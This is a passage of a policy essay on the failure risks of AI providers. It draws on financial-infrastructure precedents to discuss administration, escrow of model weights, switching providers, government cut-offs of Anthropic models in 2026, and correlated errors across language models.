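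Ennis and Price (2015), in *Discount Window Lending*, trace the failure to a flaw in new software. The flaw appeared when the bank processed 32,000 transactions, which it first did on 20 November, and it damaged the database that showed where each bond should go. The next day bonds kept arriving and the bank kept paying for them, but it couldn't send them on and collect the money.

By 14:15 the bank's account was overdrawn by more than $20 billion, and by 20:30 by nearly $30 billion. The New York Fed kept its payment system open until 02:15 the next morning to give the bank time to deliver some bonds and borrow in the market. It then lent the bank the remaining $22.6 billion, about one and a half times the bank's total assets, against the undelivered bonds and the bank's own assets. The bank fixed its computers later that day and repaid the loan. It paid 7.5% interest, about $4.7 million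 for one night.

On the second day, the New York Fed stopped accepting transfers to the bank for about an hour and a half, which gave some idea of the alternative. Other firms became less willing and able to send bonds to one another. Fed chair Paul Volcker told Congress that the effects on markets and risk had been "well contained" (Federal Reserve, 1985).

The loan worked without repairing the software because other firms needed money, which the Fed could supply in any amount, and because the stuck bonds were excellent collateral. If an AI provider's weights are destroyed, or its engineers can't get the model to run, a central bank has nothing to lend that would help. A loan could help a provider that has a working model and can't pay to run it. But the provider's main collateral would be the model itself, and since 2010 American law has barred the Fed from using its emergency powers to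 rescue a single company from bankruptcy.

### What an administrator of an AI provider would need

| Item | What it's for | How the administrator could lose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The model can't run without them | A lender claims them, or someone deletes them |
| Serving code | Loads the model onto chips and directs requests to it | It works only on one type of chip, or nobody documented it |
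| Computing contracts | Give access to chips, power and networks | The supplier cancels and rents the chips to someone else |
| Staff | Repair faults and protect the weights | Competitors hire them |
| Customer data | Accounts, saved work and customers' adapted models | Privacy law prevents a transfer to the new owner |
| Safety monitoring | Detects misuse and blocks dangerous requests | The administrator or a buyer cuts it to save money |

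These items are of little use separately. A competitor that buys the weights but not the serving code may need weeks to get the same answers from the model, and a hospital's adapted version may stop working even if the standard one runs well.

Safety monitoring is the easiest to neglect, because customers may not notice when it stops. Many of a provider's safeguards are separate from the model's weights, such as programs that screen requests, records of banned accounts and staff who investigate suspicious use. An administrator whose only duty is to keep the service running might treat these as an unnecessary expense. A law for AI should therefore require the administrator to keep the service safe as well as running, and let the administrator withdraw a model that has become dangerous even if users still depend on it.

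### The first 30 days

Consider again the invented provider that spends $400 million a month on computers that answer requests and $100 million on the people who run the service. It enters administration with $150 million in cash. Its customers normally pay $600 million a month, but half of them now withhold payment, and the rest pay in the fourth week. A reasonable plan for the administrator would be:

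1. On day 1, take over the bank accounts, the cloud accounts and the access keys to the weights. Stop all training, and tell customers which services will continue.
2. By day 7, sign agreements with the essential staff and confirm which users get priority if capacity runs short.
3. By day 21, run the model at a second host with real customers' traffic, and let possible buyers examine the contracts.
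4. By day 28, choose a buyer or secure the money for a second month.

The month costs $500 million and the administrator has $450 million, counting customers' payments, which leaves a $50 million shortfall. Timing is a bigger problem than the shortfall. If cloud suppliers demand the month's $400 million in advance, the administrator needs another $250 million on the first morning. If the law makes them supply on credit, as the British Act would, the $150 million on hand pays the staff until customers' money arrives. Such a rule can therefore keep the service running for nearly four weeks at no cost to the government.

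This does cost the suppliers money. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is for $1.25 billion a month, so 28 days of unpaid bills would come to almost $1.2 billion. A supplier owed that much might well persuade a court that it was suffering hardship, particularly if it had borrowed to build the data centre. A supplier abroad might ignore the order.

American bankruptcy law already stops most suppliers from cancelling a contract just because a customer has filed for protection. An American provider might therefore keep its computers for a while without any new regime. But the court would be acting for creditors, who might prefer to sell the remaining time on the chips to a competitor and shut down the model. Nobody in the case would have a duty to users, such as hospitals, that still needed the model.

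Staff are harder to keep than suppliers. The British Act prevents a parent company from withdrawing people it has lent to the failed company, but no law can make an engineer stay. If 300 people are essential and each gets $200,000 for staying 90 days, the bonuses total $60 million, which is less than five days of computing costs. The administrator should offer the bonuses in the first week, before competitors make their own offers, and should include the people who monitor safety.

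If the search for a buyer took a year, as it nearly did for Bulb, the provider would need $6 billion to run at full size, before counting any income. Member banks might supply that money for a payment system, but they won't for a model provider. The FSB's list of tools includes a promising alternative, the bail-in bond. The company sells the bond in normal times, and regulators can require it to keep the proceeds in safe assets that it can use only in resolution. If the company fails, the authority converts the bond into shares, so the administrator can spend the proceeds and the company no longer has to repay the bond. Investors would want a high interest rate for taking that risk, but the money would be available on the first day of resolution.

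### Escrow, another host or public operation

With escrow, the provider gives an independent agent a copy of everything needed to run the model, and the agent releases it if the provider fails. Businesses have long done this with ordinary software. For AI, the weights alone would be nearly useless, so the deposit must also include the serving code, settings, safety filters and instructions. The provider must update the deposit with every version that critical users rely on. Once a year, an authority should have a separate team rebuild the service from the deposit on rented chips and compare its answers with the provider's.

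The main drawback of escrow is the risk of theft. If each copy of the weights has a 1% risk of being stolen in a year and the risks are independent, keeping five copies instead of one raises the risk that at least one is stolen from 1% to about 4.9%. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without the provider's filters or account bans, and nobody can take the copy back. If the model could help someone build a weapon, its theft might be worse than the shutdown the escrow was meant to prevent.

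Encryption helps protect the copy while it is in storage. The agent can split the key into five shares and give them to five organisations, so that any three can rebuild it but two can't learn anything about it. Unlocking the weights then takes several dishonest people or several break-ins. The protection ends when a new host loads the model to serve customers, so the host needs security as good as the original provider's before anyone releases the key.

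Agreeing on a transfer in advance can avoid the need for the extra copy. If the developer failed, a contract could let a cloud company that already sells access to the model continue for, say, twelve months and take over the developer's own API customers. The cloud company would already have the chips, the weights and much of the serving code. Many financial infrastructures lack this advantage, and CPMI-IOSCO warn that moving their critical services to another operator is often impractical.

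However, the cloud company may be one of the failed developer's main creditors and sell a competing model, which would give it reasons to raise prices or push customers towards its own product. The contract should fix the price for critical users, require the host to maintain full safety monitoring, and specify who decides whether to withdraw the model. The host should also practise with the developer's safety staff before any failure, because it can't learn to recognise a new kind of misuse from a list of filters.

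The state could also run the model itself. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) recommends public options as one way to counter concentration in AI. An existing public operator would be a credible emergency host because it would already have chips and engineers. A ministry without either would probably end up hiring the failed company's staff at higher salaries than it usually pays. It would also gain access to millions of private conversations, including those of people in other countries. Bulb's arrangement, in which the government paid and an administrator ran the company, avoids some of these problems.

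For most providers, transferring the service to a host that already runs the model looks like the best first choice. Escrow makes sense for models that only the developer runs, if a thief couldn't do too much harm with them. Public operation is worth preparing only as a last resort, for uses that no private host will take on.

### Does the prospect of rescue encourage risk?

All these arrangements can create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Suppose an AI provider can sign a computing contract with an even chance of gaining $8 billion or losing $10 billion. The contract loses $1 billion on average, so sensible investors would reject it. If they expect the government to cover $6 billion of the loss, their possible loss falls to $4 billion and the contract gains them $2 billion on average. They would then approve it, and taxpayers would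 bear an average cost of $3 billion.

Ennis and Price argue that if brokers know the Fed will cover a clearing bank's computer failure, they have less reason to choose a reliable bank, and the bank has less reason to pay for backup sites and testing. The interest rate on the 1985 loan was also below the market rate. Volcker and the head of the New York Fed both supported charging a penalty rate in such cases, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986) followed the next May.

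Ennis and Price also question whether the rescue was justified, because everyone in the clearing system had contracts with one another and could have bargained over who would pay for a failure. That objection is somewhat persuasive when applied to a software company that chose its AI provider to save money, but much less so when applied to a patient whose hospital relies on a model, because the patient has no contract with the provider and probably doesn't know it exists.

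The main reply to the moral hazard argument is that planned resolution makes a rescue less likely. If a government can keep the service running only by rescuing the whole company, it will be tempted to do so when hospitals are about to lose the service, even if it promised not to. If it can keep the service running while shareholders lose their investment, managers lose their jobs and lenders take losses, it can let the company fail. Investors who expect it to do so will demand a higher return for funding a risky provider.

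This reply is convincing about investors but less so about customers, who keep their service even if the company fails and so have less reason to pay for a backup. An authority can limit this problem by guaranteeing continuity only for critical uses and only for a fixed period, and by charging the users who benefit.

The issue became public in November 2025, when OpenAI was planning to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. At a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help finance its chips by making loans cheaper. She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,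 wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that if it failed, other companies would serve its customers.

Reporters then pointed to a letter OpenAI had sent to the White House in October. It asked for a wider tax credit that would cover AI data centres, and for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman had said he considered support for American chip factories a different matter. He had a point, because a tax credit lowers the cost of building whether or not the company later fails, whereas a guarantee pays out when a borrower fails. But subsidies can still encourage overbuilding, and lenders may take them as a sign that the government wouldn't let the industry collapse.

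A loan guarantee of the kind Friar described would have protected OpenAI's lenders without obliging anyone to keep ChatGPT running. A resolution plan would require someone to keep the service running but would not protect the lenders. It would also make Sacks's promise easier to keep. Without a plan, keeping that promise depends on other providers having enough spare capacity and on customers being able to move to them in time.

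## Make it possible to switch providers

When an AI provider fails, users can avoid much of the harm if they can move quickly to another provider. Financial regulation has four tools that make it easier to choose or leave an infrastructure. Each solves a different problem and is covered by a separate principle in the PFMI, though people often call all four interoperability.

| Tool | What it lets a firm do | PFMI principle | Nearest equivalent for AI |
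| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair access | Join an infrastructure on published terms | 18 | Buy access to a model on published terms |
| Common message formats | Use much the same software with several infrastructures | 22 | Use a common API |
| Portability | Move positions and collateral to another clearing member | 14 | Export data, prompts and records |
| Links between clearing houses | Trade with a firm that uses a different clearing house | 20 | Providers that answer each other's customers in an outage |

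### Fair access and common formats

A financial market infrastructure has to base its conditions for joining on risk. A clearing house can turn away a firm with too little capital to back its trades, but it shouldn't turn one away for competing with the clearing house's owner.

Common message formats make it cheaper to join a second system. The ISO 20022 standard defines the parts of a payment message, such as the payer's name and the amount. T2 has used it since March 2023 and Fedwire since July 2025, so a bank can prepare payments for both from much the same data. The bank still can't send money through either system unless it, or another bank acting for it, has an account there.

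*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes an access rule that would stop a foundation model provider from cutting off customers for competing with it, or giving them slower service or worse prices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their models to software companies and also compete with those companies' products. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool that used Claude, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. The paper notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act already bans similar behaviour by large platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

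An access rule for AI would need an exception for risk, like the one in the rule for clearing houses. Providers must be able to refuse people who want help with a weapon. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations that would use it to fix their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But a provider could invent a safety reason to refuse a competitor. Published terms, a written explanation for each refusal and a quick appeal would make that harder.

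### Links between clearing houses

In European share trading, the two sides of a trade can often use different clearing houses. Cboe Clear Europe, LCH in London and SIX x-clear in Switzerland have links with one another. If a bank that uses LCH buys shares from a bank that uses Cboe Clear, the trade becomes three contracts:

1. The seller sells the shares to Cboe Clear.
2. Cboe Clear sells them to LCH.
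3. LCH sells them to the buyer.

Links between clearing houses remove most of the netting penalty that pushes firms towards a single house. In the earlier example, A, B and C had to pay 180 in total when they split their trades between two unlinked houses. If A and B use one house and C uses another that is linked to it, only A has to pay, and it pays 20. The first house passes 10 to B and 10 to the second house, which pays C.

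The drawback is that each clearing house now depends on the other. If Cboe Clear failed before it delivered the shares, LCH would still owe them to the buyer and might have to buy them at a higher price. The two houses therefore post margin to each other, although clearing houses normally collect initial margin without posting any. If a house holds €40 million of margin from a failed partner and loses €60 million replacing the partner's trades, its own members may have to cover the remaining €20 million, even though none of them defaulted.

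British, Dutch and Swiss regulators delayed new links between clearing houses in 2009 and 2010 until the clearing houses agreed to cover their exposures to each other properly. The EU's rules for such links apply to securities but not derivatives. A share trade usually settles within two working days, but a derivative can leave two linked clearing houses exposed to each other for years.

Two AI providers could agree to serve each other's customers during an outage. They wouldn't need to post margin, because neither would be guaranteeing the other's trades. But the link could spread the outage, since a rival's traffic may cause an already busy provider to fail its own customers. So each provider should accept only as much traffic as it has set aside chips to handle.

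### Why the EU retreated from open access for futures

The EU also tried to open exchanges and clearing houses to one another by law. Its 2014 regulation on financial markets, MiFIR, gave exchanges a right to use outside clearing houses, and clearing houses a right to clear trades from outside exchanges. This suited share trading, where firms already had some choice, but was much less welcome to groups such as Deutsche Börse, which owns both the futures exchange Eurex and the clearing house that serves it.

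The rules were due to apply from January 2018, but several large derivatives exchanges and clearing houses got exemptions until July 2020. Lawmakers then postponed the rules for exchange-traded derivatives twice, first to 2021 and then to 2023, and dropped them in a 2024 reform. The main argument for dropping them was that exchanges would have less reason to spend money designing contracts and attracting traders to them if competitors could profit from those contracts without sharing the cost.

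Open access hardly operated for these contracts, so there is little evidence on whether it would have lowered fees or discouraged investment. But the episode shows that a well-organised industry can delay an access rule until lawmakers lose interest in it.

Foundation models are more like futures than shares. A Siemens share is the same wherever it trades, but each exchange designs its own futures contracts, just as each developer designs its own models. If a law forced AI providers to share their weights, the objection about investment would be even stronger than it was for futures, because training costs so much. Rules on interfaces and on customers' own data require providers to give up far less, so they are more likely to survive.

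### How Lehman's clients moved

Many firms can use a clearing house only through one of its members. If that member fails, its clients need to move their positions and collateral to another member, which is called porting. Otherwise the clearing house closes their trades, and a client that was using those trades to offset a risk is exposed to it again.

Lehman's failure in September 2008 tested porting in the United States and Europe. Barclays bought Lehman's US brokerage business within days, and most futures clients moved to Barclays with their positions open. In London, Lehman's main European company went into administration without a buyer. Clearing houses moved some of its clients to other members and closed the positions of others. The company had also failed to keep a lot of its clients' money separate from its own, and the dispute over who could claim that money reached the UK Supreme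 Court in 2012.

Porting therefore worked best where a single buyer was ready to take all the clients. Porting also depends on accurate records and on collateral that the failed firm hasn't mixed with its own. When the broker MF Global failed in 2011 with a shortfall of about $1.6 billion in its customers' accounts, many clients moved to new brokers with only part of their collateral. EU law now requires clearing members to offer clients individual accounts, which make it much easier to tell what belongs to each client.

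Even with perfect records, clients can move only if another clearing member accepts them. That member must check them and commit capital during a crisis, and a few banks clear for most clients. An AI customer that has exported all its data may also struggle to find another provider with enough capacity.

### What moves to another model

An AI customer can move everything it owns and still get different answers.

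| Part of the system | What the customer can move | Work at the new provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and past answers | Usually all of them | Check formats and privacy terms |
| Prompts (the instructions given to the model) | The text | Revise and test |
| Connections to databases and other tools | Most of the software | Check permissions and test how the model uses the tools |
| Search index | The original documents | Usually rebuild the index, if it depends on the old provider's model |
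| Adapted model | The training examples, but usually not the weights | Train and test again |
| Safety checks | The rules and test cases | Look for new kinds of failure |

A common interface reduces the work of connecting AI applications to tools and data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, is one such standard. An insurer can put an MCP server in front of its policy database. The server lists the actions available to the application, such as looking up a policy, and the information each one needs. Applications built on Claude or GPT can then use the same server.

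MCP doesn't standardise how an application connects to the model itself, but many providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, and other software can translate between formats. Connecting to another model is now a small job for many customers.

Two models can accept the same prompt and reach different decisions, whereas an instruction to pay €500 should move €500 in any payment system that accepts it. Suppose the insurer tests its old model and a new one on 2,000 old claims, and each decides 96% correctly. Each makes 80 mistakes, but the old model wrongly rejects 20 valid claims and the new one wrongly rejects 60. If the insurer handles 6,000 similar claims a day and nobody catches the mistakes, switching raises wrongful rejections from 60 to 180 a day, even though the accuracy score is the same. The insurer therefore has to test for the mistakes that hurt people most. It has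 to repeat those tests for agents, because a different decision at one step can change every later step.

Portability rules can still save users from starting over. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) proposes that people should be able to transfer their personal data directly between AI services, including data that personalises the service, but not the provider's training data or weights. That seems a sensible boundary for individuals. A business would also need its logs and test cases to compare the new model's answers with the old one's.

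### How far the EU Data Act reaches

The EU's Data Act has given customers a right to switch between "data processing services" since September 2025. The category covers cloud computing, including software that runs in the cloud. To qualify, a service must give customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. A model API fits this definition fairly well, because customers share the provider's chips and can increase or reduce their use as needed. The point is open to dispute, however, because the definition doesn't mention foundation models and a provider might argue that it sells answers rather than computing resources.

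If the Act applies, the main rules are:

- The contract can require at most two months' notice, followed by a transition of up to 30 days. The provider can extend the transition to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible.
- The customer can export its inputs, its outputs and related data, but not the provider's trade secrets.
- Providers can't charge for switching from 12 January 2027. Until then they can charge only what it costs them. They can still pass on the cost of transferring data for a customer that uses two services in parallel.

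The Act also distinguishes between infrastructure, such as rented computers, and software. An infrastructure provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results at its new provider. A software provider mainly has to offer open interfaces and a usable export of the data. A model API probably counts as software, so the law would help a customer take its prompts to another provider but wouldn't ensure that the new model responds to them in the same way.

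A customer that runs an open-weight model on rented computers benefits much more from the Act, because it can load the same weights at another cloud. It still has to do some testing, but it doesn't have to learn how a different model behaves.

These rules suit a planned move, but a right to leave in three months is little help to an emergency call centre that needs a replacement within five minutes.

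### A switching plan for insurance claims

The insurer with 6,000 claims a day has decided that urgent claims, such as those from families who can't live in their homes, must get an answer the same day, and that routine claims can wait ten working days. About 600 claims a day are urgent. If the model stops, 60 trained employees can each handle 15 claims a day by hand, or 900 in total.

Here is how long a switch could take with and without preparation. The figures are invented.

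| Stage | No preparation | Prepared backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract and security review | 20 working days | Already done |
| Connection | 5 working days | 1 hour |
| Revalidation | 15 working days | 4 hours, because the last full test was recent |
| Capacity | 10 working days, during revalidation | 60% at once, 100% from the sixth day |
| Time until the model handles claims | 40 working days | 5 hours |

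Capacity is easy to overlook because a test uses so little of it. If each claim takes 40,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), handling 6,000 claims over a ten-hour day takes 400,000 tokens a minute. A new customer limited to 100,000 tokens a minute could process only 1,500 claims a day.

Without preparation, the staff can answer every urgent claim but only 300 routine ones a day. After ten days they have finished 3,000 routine claims, little more than half of those that arrived on the first day. After 40 days the backlog reaches 204,000. If the new model then handles 6,000 claims a day and the staff keep doing 900, clearing the backlog takes another 227 working days.

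With a prepared backup, the model and staff together handle 2,700 claims on the first day and 4,500 on each of the next four. The backlog peaks at 9,300, and the insurer clears it on the sixteenth day. Routine claims wait less than two days longer than normal, well within the limit.

Most of the saving comes from arranging the contract and running the full test in advance, as long as the insurer keeps the test results up to date.

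### What the rules already ask of users

Britain requires this kind of preparation. Banks, insurers and some other financial firms must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption, including a time limit. They must also map the people, technology and suppliers behind each service and test it in severe but plausible scenarios. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within their impact tolerances.

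The tolerance applies to the service customers receive, not the technology behind it. If the insurer's model is down for a week but the insurer still answers urgent claims the same day, it may stay within its tolerance. This rule would also work well for hospitals and water companies because an authority can enforce it without any power over a foreign AI provider.

DORA also requires EU financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover the supplier's failure, a fall in quality and the end of the contract. The firm must identify alternatives, write a transition plan and test it sufficiently. The contract must also provide for an adequate transition period during which the supplier keeps serving the firm. This period helps if the supplier wants to end the relationship, but much less if it has gone bankrupt.

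A firm with an exit plan may still find it hard to leave its provider. Mitchell (2026), in *UK firms back open source to bolster AI sovereignty*, reports a survey of 100 British IT decision-makers by the software company Red Hat. Of those surveyed, 67% had an exit strategy in case their main AI provider restricted access, but 43% still expected a moderate to significant effect on their business. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* describes an IBM survey of 1,000 executives in 16 countries, in which 71% said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult and 91% did not fully understand what their organisations depended on. Red Hat and IBM both sell products that they market as a solution to dependence on one supplier, so the exact percentages are somewhat suspect.

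The British trade association techUK addresses the same problem in *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026), a paper for financial firms launched on 25 November. According to the launch page, the paper argues that firms need capability, control and choice at a proportionate cost, and needn't own all of their technology. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) lists the paper's recommendations, which include contract terms on the withdrawal of AI models, more consistent procurement checks and less duplication when firms assess suppliers.

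The contract terms would probably help the most, because they could give the unprepared insurer the 40 working days it needs to switch. Shared assessments would make it cheaper to add a second supplier and help small suppliers that now answer the same security questions for every bank. But techUK represents technology companies, which gain when customers can buy more easily, and a database company sponsored the launch. Shared assessments also can't show how a model will decide a particular insurer's claims, so each firm still has to test that itself.

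### Keep staff who can do the work by hand

A manual fallback needs staff who can still do the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before then, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain part of the drop, but the result is a good reason not to assume that staff will keep their skills.

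Practice can take fairly little staff time. If each of the insurer's 60 trained employees works by hand for one day a month, about three will be doing so on an average day. Together they handle around 45 claims, less than 1% of the total. They also need a way to open policies and approve payments that doesn't rely on the model.

The larger cost is keeping those 60 people employed. An insurer that has automated its claims will be tempted to let most of them go, and once they leave, a written manual procedure is of little use. The insurer could move them to other work and call them back in an emergency, which is cheaper than paying them to wait. An authority should count the trained people available on a given day and be suspicious of a plan that relies on hiring temporary staff after the model has stopped.

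### When a government cuts off access

A government can make customers stop using a provider even when the provider is solvent and all its servers are running. Anthropic's customers lost access this way twice in 2026.

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. PBS reports that in February President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already part of its military platforms. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which extended the phase-out to military contractors, according to Air Force Times (2026).

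Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Moving the work was much harder than finding a new supplier. Claude had been the only model on those networks, and the military would have to check that replacements worked as expected, according to Defense One (2026). Defence users told Capacity that the change could take up to 18 months, mostly to retrain tools, rebuild connections and revalidate systems.

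That is three times the six months they had. Some users may have exaggerated the difficulty because they wanted to keep Claude. Air Force Times found that some people were stalling and others expected the dispute to pass. But even if the true figure was half as long, they did not have enough time.

The courts have since split over the ban. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, as Weinger reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and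 cause a military operation to fail.

The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its contracts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had apparently not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

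Customers had far less notice of the other cut-off. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and that the company disabled both models for everyone that night. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Gartner, a research firm, called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using.

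The order especially disrupted security work. Companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June, MeriTalk reports. Fable returned on 1 July after almost three weeks.

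Older Claude models kept working throughout, so a customer that had saved its prompts and test results for Claude Opus 4.8 could have gone back to it the same night without changing provider. That would have failed if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. A second American provider might not have been a reliable fallback either. Chatham House reports that in June, under government pressure, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners.

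In July a House of Commons committee cited both cases and warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology. eWEEK's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) advises firms to check what their contracts say about export controls and loss of access, and to find out how long switching providers would take. Running an open-weight model on its own computers protects a firm better, because no provider can switch the model off remotely. But the model may be less capable, and a government could still ban its use.

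Financial sanctions often include a period to wind down existing business. When the EU decided in March 2022 to cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main network for international payment messages, it gave ten days' notice. American sanctions often come with temporary licences for closing existing contracts. An export order for AI could give registered critical users 30 days, unless the model is too dangerous to run for another day. Customers can't secure this time by contract, because the provider has to obey the order.

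### When everyone switches at once

Any one of the ten hospitals in the earlier example could switch providers, but they could not all switch at once. The same problem can affect a whole market. If a provider with a share *s* of the market stops, the others must increase their combined output by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to serve everyone.

| Failed provider's share | Extra capacity the others need |
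| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |

Providers are unlikely to keep 67% spare capacity idle for a rare failure. Serving only the critical users is much more realistic. If critical users make up 5% of demand at every provider, those at a provider with 40% of the market account for 2% of all demand. The remaining providers could serve them with about 3.3% more capacity.

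Customers can pay a backup provider to reserve capacity, but the provider may sell the same chips to several customers. This is reasonable only if those customers rely on different main providers.

Principle 4 of the PFMI has a useful rule for a similar problem. A clearing house must hold enough money to cover the default of the member that would cause its largest loss in extreme but plausible conditions. Some of the most important clearing houses must cover two members defaulting at once.

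A provider that sells backup capacity could follow the same rule. Suppose it has promised 30 units to customers of provider A, 20 to customers of provider B and 10 to customers of provider C. It needs at least 30 units to cover the failure of any one of them, and 50 to cover the failure of any two. If A and B rent the same data centre, it should treat them as one provider and hold 50 units even if it plans for only one failure.

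## Limit errors that many users share

An insurer with a tested backup model, reserved capacity and 60 trained staff can get through an outage. These preparations don't help if its main model is running normally but rejects the same kind of valid claim at every insurer that uses it.

### How often two models are wrong together

Errors are correlated when several models or users make them together more often than they would by chance. Suppose an insurer uses one model to decide claims and a second to check the decisions, and each is wrong on 10% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of claims (10% of 10%). But if the second model is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is, both are wrong on 6%, and the insurer misses six times as many mistakes as it expected.

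Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this. If the models have error rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

share of cases where both are wrong = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. In the insurer's case, *ρ* is about 0.56.

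Correlation also changes who gets hurt, even when each firm's error rate stays the same. Suppose 20 lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, practically every good applicant can get a loan somewhere. If all 20 rely on one model that gives the same answer about an applicant every time, 10% of good applicants can't get a loan anywhere.

### How a better tool can make every firm worse off

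Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. In a 2021 paper, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if nothing breaks and the algorithm is more accurate than what each user had before.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one of the same three candidates, two strong and one weak, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. A recruiter ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm ranks the weak candidate first 5% of the time, second 45% and last 50%, so its first choice is much more reliable.

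| Method | Chance that a firm hires the weak candidate |
| --- | --- |
| Both use their own recruiters | 24% each |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 13.5% for that firm, 26.6% for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 25% each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each is slightly worse off than if neither did. The firm that chooses second must take the second name on the same list, which is the weak candidate 45% of the time. If it used a separate recruiter instead, it would get a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates.

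The result depends on how often the algorithm produces each ranking. If it ranked the weak candidate second only 35% of the time and last 60%, both firms would gain from sharing it. Monoculture can therefore do harm, but how much depends on how accurate real models are and how much their mistakes overlap.

### What tests of real models found

The largest study of this overlap is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another, run by the company HuggingFace. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace the figures were 42% and 13%. (This 60% measures whether two wrong models agree, whereas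 the 60% in the insurer's example measures how often the second is wrong when the first is.)

Models from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, after the researchers allowed for other factors such as accuracy. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. If that pattern has continued, the models customers most want to buy are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

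Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably choose them too. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from insurance claims. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which 20 models rated 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In one simulated market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview. With a different model at each firm, about 20% got none. Some of these people were no doubt unsuitable for the job, but the 20 models gave them far fewer than 20 separate chances.

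Newer studies cover larger groups of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on open-ended maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only about 2% of problems. Because the 5.2% figure rests on just 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

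Models can all fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of them suggest. Suppose there are three models and four equally common types of question. Each model fails alone on one type, and all three fail on the fourth. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong on 25% of questions, twice the 12.5% expected under independence. To know how often all available models fail together, an authority has to measure it directly.

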